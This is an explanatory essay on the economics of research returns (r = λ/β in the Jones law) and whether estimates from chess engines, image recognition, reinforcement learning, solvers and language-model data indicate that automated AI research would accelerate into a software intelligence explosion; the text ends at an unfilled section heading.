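# Whether research returns measured in narrow software fields apply to frontier language-model research

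## The returns parameter and the step from other fields to AI

In the economics of innovation, the returns to research effort, written r, is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when the effort to improve it doubles. Economists have estimated r for crop yields, medicines, computer chips and whole economies. AI forecasters want to know r because, if AI systems come to do AI research themselves, it largely determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

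The worry (or hope) is a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better at research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes this loop. The mathematician I. J. Good had the idea in 1965, but companies have only recently begun to close the loop. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The paper concentrates on software, meaning algorithms, training methods, data and code, because a better program can go back into the research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion would occur if this loop alone, with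 the hardware held constant, made AI progress accelerate.

Improvements get harder to find, which works against the loop. Researchers have already removed duplicate text from web-scraped training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes both as gains that a field can make only once. A growing workforce speeds up progress while growing difficulty slows it, and r measures the balance between the two. Frontier language models, the systems that people expect to do the research, have a short and mostly private record. The long public records come from narrow software fields such as chess engines, and some forecasts take their r from those fields.

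### The Jones law of motion

The equation behind all this comes from the growth economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain productivity in the economy at large. In the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use, it reads:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

- A is the efficiency of the technology. For software, A doubles when a program needs half as much computation to reach the same level of performance.
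- t is time and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Dividing by A turns that speed into a proportional growth rate, so the left side is 0.5 for a program whose efficiency is rising at a rate of 50% a year.
- I is research effort at that moment: researchers, money, tests run, or some other stand-in.
- λ (lambda) is the exponent on effort. At λ = 1, twice the researchers produce twice the growth rate. At λ = 0.5 they produce only about 1.4 times, because people working at once duplicate one another. Economists call this stepping on toes.
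- β (beta) is the exponent on difficulty. Each doubling of A divides the growth that a given effort can produce by 2^β, so at β = 1 the same team makes half the proportional progress once the technology is twice as good. The usual name is fishing out.
- θ (theta) is a constant that takes care of the units. It affects how fast things happen, never whether they speed up.

Then r = λ/β, which measures the returns to research effort. If effort I and efficiency A both grow at steady rates, the left side is constant, so the right side must be constant too. That requires λ times the growth rate of I to equal β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort grows at 20% a year and efficiency at 30%, r is 1.5, and efficiency has doubled one and a half times for each doubling of effort.

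Some authors count effort as the running total of all research so far. When effort grows at a steady rate, the running total grows at the same rate, so the two conventions give the same r. They can give different values when effort jumps.

The law simplifies research effort to a single number, which makes enough weak researchers a perfect substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, which he finds implausible. The simplification may do little harm in a chess project, but it matters more in AI research, where the question is what happens when a lab adds a million copies of the same model.

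### Why the threshold is 1

Now let AI do all the research. The derivation in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI) takes one substitution. If a lab has a fixed stock of computing power c, and A measures how much research labour each unit of computing power can supply, then research effort is I = cA. Put that into the law and it becomes:

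(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Let r = λ/β. If r > 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If r < 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress fades. If r = 1, growth continues at a constant rate.

The ratio r = λ/β determines only whether growth speeds up or slows down. A field with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5 and a field with λ = 1 and β = 1.25 both have r = 0.8, but each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7% in the first and 16% in the second.

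Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make the same point without exponents. They imagine one AI researcher running on a fixed set of chips and writing one paper a month. The papers only make the AI more efficient to run, not smarter, so each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes two papers. Eth and Davidson then compare two cases, one in which each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one in which it takes 1.5 times as many. The fourth row below extends their example by one step.

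| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, rising by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, while the workforce doubles from one doubling to the next. If the number of papers required for each doubling triples, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 0.63. If the requirement rises by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds eight months, and r is about 1.7. Doubling times stay constant when the requirement exactly doubles, matching the growth of the workforce.

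The toy model's infinitely many doublings in eight months follow from its arithmetic. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and reads such models as claims about a stretch of the curve before something else takes over. He also notes that the toy model omits the time each cycle takes. If building each new generation of AI takes some minimum time, growth can still be extremely fast, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time. Frontier training runs can currently take three months or more, so the omission is significant.

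Progress can slow down and still be fast. Eth and Davidson imagine that efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and that r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency improves about thirtyfold in 300 days, at a time when the systems are already good enough to replace the researchers. Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but for someone worried about the first twelve months, that may matter less than the starting speed.

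Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which complicates comparisons between papers because it generally differs from the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5.

### Training, runtime and sample efficiency

The substitution I = cA works for one kind of efficiency, and the historical data often concern another.

Runtime efficiency (also called inference efficiency) is how little computation a finished system needs to do its work. Training efficiency is how little computation it takes to build a system that reaches a given score. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learning system needs, such as how little play a program needs to become good at an Atari game.

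Strictly, the threshold of r = 1 applies to runtime efficiency, because the number of AI researchers that fit on a fixed set of chips depends on how much compute each one needs to run. Halving the compute needed to train a model does not directly add researchers. It can help indirectly, because a lab can use the saved compute to train a larger and more capable model, or finish its training runs sooner, but including that effect in the law requires an estimate of how many extra researchers a given gain in ability is worth. Epoch AI acknowledges that its data for image recognition measure training efficiency and its data for reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward) measure sample efficiency, and that neither exactly matches the model in which r = 1 is the dividing line.

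The mismatch may matter little in image recognition. Eth and Davidson cite work by OpenAI in which the computation needed to run a system of fixed quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, while the computation needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months for running and about every 16 months for training. But this evidence comes from only one field, and an early one. Tadepalli thinks the distinction matters enough that he starts his estimate from the falling cost of running language models. Because the runtime data are thin, he then pools that figure with three estimates based on training, which lowers his rate of efficiency progress by about a fifth.

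### Why anyone looks at chess

The law has three unknowns, λ, β and θ, so fitting it requires knowing the technology's efficiency on at least four dates and the effort spent between them. Real data are noisy, so in practice more dates are needed. Very few fields have such data.

Computer chess has measures of both research effort and efficiency. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, has a public history in which its developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds. Because the relation between playing strength and thinking time is known, these gains can be converted into efficiency, measured by the extra computation that would have produced the same strength. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency, and they measured effort by the number of tests developers run each day, which the project also publishes. The rules of chess were the same in 2013 and 2024,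 so a doubling of efficiency means much the same thing at the start and end of the series.

The other narrow fields have clear scores but less detailed historical data. For image recognition, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be made true) and linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints), Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of improvement for each field over a span of years, which they compared with the number of authors publishing on the subject.

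Researchers chose these fields much more for their available data than for any likeness to language-model research. Data availability limited older studies too. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose 2020 paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find made r a familiar quantity, wanted to include the falling price of light but could not construct a research series that covered electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. For frontier AI, the obstacle is mainly secrecy. Chan and colleagues write that a proper estimate requires knowing how companies divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, and much of that information stays inside the companies.

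Chess has the best data, and they measure runtime efficiency, which is the right kind. But a chess engine is very different from a language model. Image recognition is closer because it is a branch of machine learning, but its data are sparse and measure training efficiency. Epoch AI gives chess more weight because its data are better, while Eth and Davidson give image recognition more weight because it is more relevant. The choice matters because the central estimate is slightly below 1 for chess and above 1 for image recognition.

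### The inference in three steps

Anyone who takes r from a narrow field and uses it to forecast a software intelligence explosion is relying on three claims:

1. The value measured in the narrow field is the true value for that field.
2. Language-model research has the same value.
3. The value stays the same when AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of hardware.

Even with good records, r can be measured wrongly, and research effort is harder to measure than output. For a chess engine, a researcher might count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count can grow much faster because it starts from a lower base. Since r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, faster growth in effort gives a smaller r. Suppose efficiency grows at 60% a year. If the narrow count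 also grows at 60%, r is 1; if the broad count grows at 20%, r is 3. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of effort fits the data better than the assumption that effort has no influence at all, so the data may not show which count to use. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since people may move into a field because progress there looks easy.

The case for applying this value of r to language models is that software research is the nearest available stand-in for AI research, as Epoch AI argues. This is reasonable, but r summarizes one field's history empirically, and it varies enormously between fields. Bloom and colleagues put it at about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole, while Davidson's earlier work put it at about 7 for computer hardware. Values for software fields may be closer together, but their range still includes 1. Language models, unlike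 chess engines, also take on new kinds of work from one generation to the next, and the law has no separate term for that. An estimate made directly from language-model research would make this step unnecessary, but it would still have to be a good measurement and to hold when AIs do the research and hardware is fixed.

The change to AI researchers working on fixed hardware is the hardest to check, because nobody has seen it. All the software estimates come from years when computing power was growing, so they may credit researchers with some gains that came from the added computing power. Eth and Davidson also suggest that each jump in computing power may have opened up algorithms that only make sense at the new scale, giving researchers a fresh supply of easy gains. With fixed hardware that supply would stop, and β could be larger than the historical record suggests. *Will Compute Bottlenecks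 Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) implies that r > 1 is no longer the right condition if research also needs computing power for experiments and extra thinking is a poor substitute for it. Estimates of λ come from human researchers, and the history of Stockfish cannot settle whether a hundred thousand copies of one model would get in each other's way more or less than a hundred thousand people would.

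These errors may point in different directions. Ord notes that a model in which AI only gets cheaper to run gives something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate for a similar reason. Their best guess for r from the historical record is 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. The threshold of 1 is at the bottom of the first range but in the middle of the second, so this one adjustment, which they made by judgement, makes it uncertain whether r exceeds the threshold, when the first range suggested fairly confidently that it did.

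## Estimates from chess, image recognition, reinforcement learning and solvers

Most of the estimates for narrow fields come from the survey by Erdil and colleagues, which mainly compares methods of estimating research returns and uses the software fields as worked examples. They could fit the Jones law to chess because its data series is long. For each of the other four fields they had only a single average rate, which is too little to fit the law, so they combined it with prior assumptions about λ and β. The chess result is therefore a different kind of evidence from the other four, which are updated assumptions.

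### Stockfish, 2013 to 2024

The fit sets the 255 efficiency measurements against the daily test counts, averaged over the previous 30 days. Developers run the tests on Fishtest, a distributed platform for trying out proposed changes to the engine. (These tests are computer experiments, so the input is not purely human thinking.)

Integrating the Jones law between two dates turns it into a statement about how far the engine should have moved in between:

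A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I(t)^λ dt

A^β grows each day in proportion to that day's effort raised to the power λ. Real improvements arrive irregularly, so Erdil and colleagues added random noise. They used a family of distributions that allows occasional large upward jumps, rather than a normal distribution, because Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions. They then estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed series most probable, and calculated standard errors by repeating the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data.

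| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β (difficulty) | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ (effort at a given moment) | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

By these estimates, running twice as many tests speeds up progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28%. The estimate of r is a little over one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the fit does not rule out a value of 1. Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against runaway progress, provided that AI research resembles work on chess engines.

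To test whether the number of tests influences progress at all, Erdil and colleagues forced λ to zero, so that efficiency improves on its own schedule regardless of testing, and checked how much worse the model fit. For Stockfish, the fit was clearly worse (p = 0.004), meaning that if tests had no influence, a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. They also fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The version with λ free assigned the later data a probability about 16 times higher. This is modest support for an influence, and it depends somewhat on where the data are split. They chose 80% so that the 2020 leap would be in the portion used for fitting. With an earlier split, the result depended on which version happened to leave more room for big jumps.

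The best-known data set in the literature, Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy, gives even weaker evidence. When Erdil and colleagues ran the same test on it, they could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers has no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Researchers and productivity both rose smoothly, with a correlation of 0.97, so nearly seventy yearly observations provide about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. Stockfish's tests and efficiency were much less correlated, so chess yields usable values for both exponents.

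Even with data this good, the direction of causation is uncertain, a problem economists call endogeneity. Developers might run more tests when the engine looks easy to improve. The usual remedy is an instrument, an outside factor that changes effort and affects progress only through effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but found none with enough data. They think the bias could run in either direction, and that correcting for it could overturn the finding that the input matters.

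The other problem is that the estimates depend on how the model treats noise. One version gives each unit of effort its own random shock, while another applies the same shock to all effort spent at the same moment. The versions differ in a single term, but Erdil and colleagues report that the choice between them substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r. There is no strong theoretical reason to prefer either. The standard error of 0.15 comes from resampling within one version, so it doesn't include this uncertainty.

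### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

The shortcut for r, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort, greatly overestimates it for chess. Fishtest activity grew 23% a year and Stockfish's efficiency grew 55%, which gives 2.4. That is almost three times the fitted value, and it is above the threshold while the fitted value is below it.

Dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort gives the exact return under steady growth. Erdil and colleagues show that this shortcut also works when effort keeps rising and λ is large. Stockfish meets neither condition, because its λ is about 0.4 and its growth had not settled. The shortcut counts all progress as the result of growing effort, including progress the original team would have made without new staff. If a project's staff never grew, the engine would still improve because the same people kept working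 on it, but the growth rate of effort would be zero and the estimated return would be infinite.

The fitted exponents imply that Stockfish was far from its steady growth rate. With tests growing at 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 19% a year (0.825 × 23%), but it was actually 55%. At that pace, rising difficulty lowers the growth rate by about 26% a year in relative terms (0.476 × 55%), while the extra tests raise it by only about 9% (0.392 × 23%). Under the fitted law, the growth rate therefore falls by roughly 17% a year, apart from the leap in 2020. A project behaves this way while it works through a stock of easy improvements, and during that time the ratio of efficiency growth to test growth overestimates research returns. After a sudden surge in effort, the ratio underestimates them until efficiency catches up.

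The fitted 0.825 is not the true value either, for the reasons above. But it uses the timing of 255 measurements, while the ratio uses only two averages. Erdil and colleagues treat the gap between the two estimates as a warning that quick estimates of r can be wrong by a factor of three or more. This matters beyond chess because most fields have only the two averages.

### One growth rate per field

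For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian updating. They started with a prior, a spread of values that seemed plausible before looking at the data, and narrowed it using one observation, the field's average rate of improvement. They took the author counts from OpenAlex, a public database of research papers.

| Field | Kind of efficiency | Doubling time | Input: authors of papers on | Ratio of growth rates | r, median | r, 90% interval |
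|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Training: computation needed to reach a given accuracy | 9 months (2012–2022) | Computer vision and deep learning | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Sample: practice needed to reach a given Atari score | 11 months (2015–2019) | Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Runtime, inferred from the number of problems solved | 2 years (1997–2018) | Boolean satisfiability | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
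| Linear programming | Runtime: time needed to solve a problem | 6.3 years (1998–2018) | Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The prior was deliberately vague. λ and β each had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from about 0.08 to 12.7, which puts r anywhere from 0.03 to 37. The intervals in the table are much narrower because even one observation constrains the ratio λ/β, but it constrains each exponent very little. For SAT solvers, the 90% interval for λ still runs from 0.4 to 11. The median λ is above 1 in all four fields. Taken literally, this would mean that researchers working at the same time help one another more than they get in one another's way. Chess, the only field with the data to estimate λ itself, gave 0.39.

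The Bayesian medians also stay close to the simple ratios of growth rates, differing by about 1% in image recognition, 5% in reinforcement learning, 15% in SAT solvers and 29% in linear programming. So for three of the four fields, the Bayesian estimate is roughly the ratio of growth rates with an error bar, and that ratio is the method that failed for chess.

The prior is partly responsible for this. Besides λ and β, it needed a time scale, which is a guess at how fast a field was progressing at the start of the period. Erdil and colleagues set the time scale so that steady exponential growth in both effort and efficiency would be the typical outcome, because many fields look like that. This is reasonable, but it favors the steady growth that dividing growth rates requires, and Stockfish did not meet that condition. If image recognition was as far from steady growth as chess was, its r would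 be about 0.5, well below the bottom of its 90% interval. Nobody knows whether it was, because a single average rate doesn't show whether progress was slowing.

Nobody can test the model's fit, because a curve can always be drawn through a single data point. Erdil and colleagues say that the intervals depend on the model being right and do not capture the full uncertainty. They add that their choice of author counts affects the results and that they had no principled way to improve on it. They suggest that if the counts are poor measures of effort, the exercise still usefully demonstrates the method, though people who quote the numbers usually want the estimates themselves.

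### Where the growth rates come from

The update treats each doubling time as known exactly, so any error in it carries over to r. The size of the effect can be roughly estimated because the ratio of growth rates is proportional to the speed of progress, so if the field improved half as fast, the ratio would be half as large. The rescaled values below use this rule and leave the growth in authors unchanged.

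The SAT estimate has the least evidence behind it. It comes from *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020), which compared new software on an old computer with old software on a new one. Three solvers from 2016 to 2019 ran on a Pentium III machine from 1999, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 ran on a machine from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The new solvers on the old machine solved 106, 98 and 77 problems, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 93, 76 and 71. Each group solved 124 problems when counting those that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues saw no clear winner, and wrote in their abstract that algorithms had made at least as much difference as hardware.

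Erdil and colleagues combined that sentence with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, which they put at every two years. They inferred that if algorithms matter as much as hardware, the performance of algorithms also doubles every two years. But the experiment counted problems solved within a time limit, not speed. All the solvers in the test also ran one step at a time, and doubling the components on a chip doesn't necessarily double the speed of such a program. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured the hardware gain for linear programming by running the same old solver on a Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor. The modern processor was about 21 times faster on average, with a range from 16 to 47, whereas Moore's law would suggest a factor of about a thousand over twenty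 years.

A twenty-fold gain in twenty years is a doubling every 4.6 years. If the hardware gain for SAT was similar, the ratio of growth rates falls from 4.17 to about 1.8. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found even slower progress in the 2007 to 2011 SAT competitions she examined, where solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year on fixed hardware. That would bring the ratio down to between 0.6 and 1.7. She also found that surveys using problems picked in hindsight showed much faster gains.

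"At least as much" is a lower bound, though, and the newest solvers may depend on features of modern machines that the 1999 computer lacked. On the 2019 machine, the newest solvers averaged 191 problems solved, compared with 80 for the old ones. Still, SAT is the only one of the five fields whose whole interval lies above 1, and that result depends on the least reliable of the four growth rates.

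The rate for linear programming is better supported. Koch and colleagues ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same computer, compared the fastest solver from each generation on every problem, and found the new generation about nine times faster on average. For mixed-integer programs, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, the gain was about fiftyfold. Erdil and colleagues used the ninefold figure. The fiftyfold figure would have given a ratio of 2.7 instead of 1.5, although the number of researchers working on mixed-integer problems may have grown at a different rate. Koch and colleagues warn that the variance is very high and that the averages considerably understate progress because they exclude problems the old solvers could not finish in a reasonable time.

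The measure of research input is doubtful here. Koch and colleagues compared mostly commercial solvers and did not know which features the companies had added. The number of people who publish papers on linear programming may have little to do with the number of programmers at those companies. Commercial interest can also affect the measurements. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) describe an earlier benchmark on which linear programming had improved faster than Moore's law for 21 years, and note that the chief executive of a solver company designed the benchmark and did the analysis.

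The nine-month doubling time for image recognition comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). The paper fitted a formula to 124 image classifiers, predicting accuracy from the computation used, the amount of training data and the year. Its 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 4 to 25 months. On the simple ratio, 4 months would give an r of about 3.3 and 25 months would give 0.5. That range is wider than the published interval for r, though it reflects uncertainty about the rate of progress alone.

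Hernandez and Brown had instead fixed a target, the accuracy of a well-known 2012 network called AlexNet, and tracked how much computation later networks needed to match it. This gave the 16-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson cite, which implies a ratio of about 0.8 and puts image recognition on the same side of the threshold as chess. Neither method is obviously better. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the fixed-target approach depends heavily on the target. In their model, the halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and under one month for 88%, because early networks could hardly have reached 88% with any amount of computation. Harder targets therefore make algorithms look more important, to the point of seeming responsible for nearly all progress.

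Estimates from reinforcement learning have the same sensitivity. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) used published training curves to find how many frames of play each program needed to match the median score of DQN, an influential program from 2015, across 57 Atari games. That number halved every 11 months. When the target was the score of a stronger program, C51, the halving time was 18 months, enough to lower the ratio from 1.66 to about 1.0. Halving times for simulated movement tasks, such as making a model cheetah run, ranged from 4 to 24 months. The Atari series is also short and uneven. Dorner found almost no progress in 2016, and the record at the time of his writing dated from 2018.

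The author count used as the input covers everyone who publishes on reinforcement learning, while the efficiency series used as the output covers only sample efficiency, or how little practice a program needs, on one set of games. Many of those researchers had other goals. Over the same years, the most ambitious Atari projects increased the practice they gave their programs 450-fold, to 90 billion frames a game, because simulated play was easy to generate and they were aiming for high scores. If the share of researchers who cared about sample efficiency changed between 2015 and 2019, the author count gives the wrong growth rate for research effort, and nobody has measured that share.

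### What can be carried to another field

Chess and the two kinds of solver measure runtime efficiency, to which the threshold of 1 applies directly. Their central values are 0.83 for chess and 1.08 and 3.54 for the solvers, the higher being SAT. The values for image recognition and reinforcement learning fall within this range but measure other things. There is no good reason to average the five estimates, because they differ in the efficiency they measure, in what counts as effort and in method, and only the chess estimate has passed any test of fit. Their average is 1.7, or 1.2 without SAT, so most of the excess over 1 comes from the SAT growth rate, which was taken from one sentence in an abstract.

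The choice of fields probably also inflates the estimates. Grace warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when people use the measure to guide their work, so progress on well-defined problems will tend to overstate the progress people care about. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson in which around half of algorithm families had improved little or not at all, and researchers seldom study the rate of progress in such families.

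Allowing for the alternative growth rates above and for two standard errors on chess, the evidence is compatible with an r from about 0.5 to about 4. That whole range is above the 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues obtained for the American economy, but it does not settle whether progress would accelerate. If AI did all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the one before at r = 0.5, and about 40% less time at r = 4.

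## Estimates made from language-model research itself

Two estimates of r come from language-model research itself. Both appear in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a November 2025 Epoch AI newsletter by Ho and Whitfill. One measures research effort by published papers, and the other by OpenAI's staff and computing power. Both rely mainly on a 2024 paper for the rate at which language models become more efficient to train.

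*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses scores from more than 200 language models released from 2012 to 2023, which measure how well each model predicts the next word in standard collections of text. The paper fits a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trained on, with each unit of size and text counting for more each year. The computation needed to reach a given score halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Forecasters usually round this to a threefold gain a year. The same method had earlier found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every nine months. The language-model estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later changes to the model.

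### Counting papers

For their paper count, Ho and Whitfill used papers that OpenAlex classifies under both natural language processing (programs that handle human language) and deep learning (the use of large neural networks). They applied the Bayesian update that Erdil and colleagues had used for the other fields, and reran image recognition and reinforcement learning for comparison. The central estimate of r is above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. Erdil and colleagues, using counts of authors, had found medians of 1.44 for image recognition and 1.58 for reinforcement learning. Ho and Whitfill write that the 90% interval for language models also exceeds 1, but they describe the three estimates together as straddling that threshold. The three intervals overlap considerably.

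This agreement is weak evidence because the language-model value relies on the same database, the same kind of prior, and a single average growth rate estimated with the method that Erdil and Besiroglu had applied to images. Efficiency grew about 7% faster in language models than in image recognition, so a slightly higher r is unsurprising. Ho and Whitfill concede that earlier estimates of this kind gave an unrealistic λ above 1, but hope that the ratio λ/β is still reliable.

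Counting papers also misses much of the research at companies that publish little. If unpublished research has grown faster than published research, the paper count understates how fast research effort has grown, which makes the estimate of r too high.

### OpenAI's staff and computing power

The second estimate uses the inputs of one company after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ho and Whitfill treat research effort as a blend of researchers' labour and computing power, and assume that efficiency has grown at a constant rate. The law of motion then reduces to the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the blend:

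r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L)

The growth rates are natural-log rates per year, so 0.69 means doubling in a year and 1.1 means tripling.

- g_K is the growth of OpenAI's annual spending on computing power, about 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year.
- g_L is the growth of its staff, about 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year.
- g_A is the growth of training efficiency, about 1.1.
- ε is the percentage by which research effort rises when computing power rises by 1%. Ho and Whitfill use 0.67.

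The growth of the blend is 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

Nobody has measured ε directly. Ho and Whitfill reason that in a competitive market a company spends on each input in proportion to what the input contributes, so the compute share of the research budget should equal ε. OpenAI budgeted $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing in 2024, a compute share of 0.59. Counting only research staff, adding their equity and including a broader set of research costs raises the share to about 0.75. The midpoint of the two estimates is 0.67. This reasoning would not hold for a company that cannot buy as many chips as it wants at the going price.

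The failure would change this estimate little. A compute share of 0.59 gives an r of 0.99, and a share of 0.75 gives 0.93. Even at the extremes, r would be 1.29 if only staff mattered and 0.85 if only computing power did. The growth rates of the inputs matter more. If staff and computing power had each only doubled every year, r would be about 1.6.

The efficiency rate matters most to the estimate of r, and it is the number Ho and Whitfill know least well. With OpenAI's inputs, r equals 1 when efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, so their threefold figure puts r just below 1.

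### Newer figures for efficiency

Later work puts the rate higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. This avoids relying on any one benchmark, which is useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to full marks.

One estimate separates the effect of algorithms from that of computing power by comparing Meta's LLaMA models, which come in families of several sizes built by the same recipe. Within a family, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of natural-log computation. Among leading models, capability at a fixed amount of training computation rose by about 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77 natural-log units, so a year of algorithmic progress raised capability as much as using about six times the computation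 would have.

The sixfold figure depends on three families of four models each. The original LLaMA models alone give a fivefold gain, the LLaMA 2 models fourfold, and the LLaMA 3.1 models twentyfold, corresponding to r values of 1.4, 1.2 and 2.6. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central figure rose to ninefold.

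In February 2026 Ho surveyed all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, which includes post-training, is a tenfold efficiency gain a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says this guess could easily change. The table keeps Ho and Whitfill's inputs and changes only the efficiency rate.

| Efficiency estimate | Gain a year | r | r over the stated range |
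|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pre-training | 3x (1.5x to 64x) | 0.96 | 0.35 to 3.6 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 6x (1x to 50x) | 1.6 | 0 to 3.4 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, best algorithms | 9x (3x to 40x) | 1.9 | 0.96 to 3.2 |
| Ho, all training | 10x (2x to 50x) | 2.0 | 0.6 to 3.4 |

The pre-training range is a 95% interval that Ho recalculated on updated data, which made it much wider than the original. The sixfold and ninefold ranges instead show the spread across the LLaMA families. Each range includes values of r both above and below 1, or misses doing so by no more than rounding error.

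Raising the yearly gain from threefold to tenfold about doubles r in the laboratory calculation, because the formula uses the natural logarithm of the gain, which rises from 1.1 to 2.3. Ho writes that the change should raise estimates of r several-fold, which is too strong for this calculation. Doubling r still moves the central value from just under the threshold to well over it.

### A constant rate of progress

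The threefold figure comes from models from 2012 to 2023, while OpenAI's input figures start at the end of 2022. The two periods barely overlap, so combining the figures assumes a constant rate of progress. If algorithms have improved faster since 2022, the calculation pairs slower progress from the earlier period with faster input growth from the later one, and its estimate of r is too low.

There is some evidence that progress has sped up. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year after it. But capability also rises with computing power, so the acceleration may not be due to better algorithms. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases that contained none. Ho and Whitfill think algorithmic progress may really have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work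 through a problem at length before answering. They call the evidence for a constant rate quite weak.

The assumption creates another problem, because the laboratory calculation uses the shortcut that gave 2.4 for Stockfish when the fitted value was 0.83. The shortcut probably causes less error for OpenAI. Under the Jones law, when effort grows steadily, the gap between the current doubling time and its eventual steady value closes at a yearly rate of λ times the growth rate of effort. That rate is about 0.09 for Stockfish, so half the gap remains after almost eight years. With the same λ and effort growing at 1.15 a year, half the gap closes in about a year and a half, and three years of OpenAI's growth would close around three quarters of it. But this λ comes from chess, and whether chess values apply to language-model research is in dispute. If λ were much lower, the gap would close more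 slowly and the shortcut would again cause a large error.

### Which laboratory has the better algorithms

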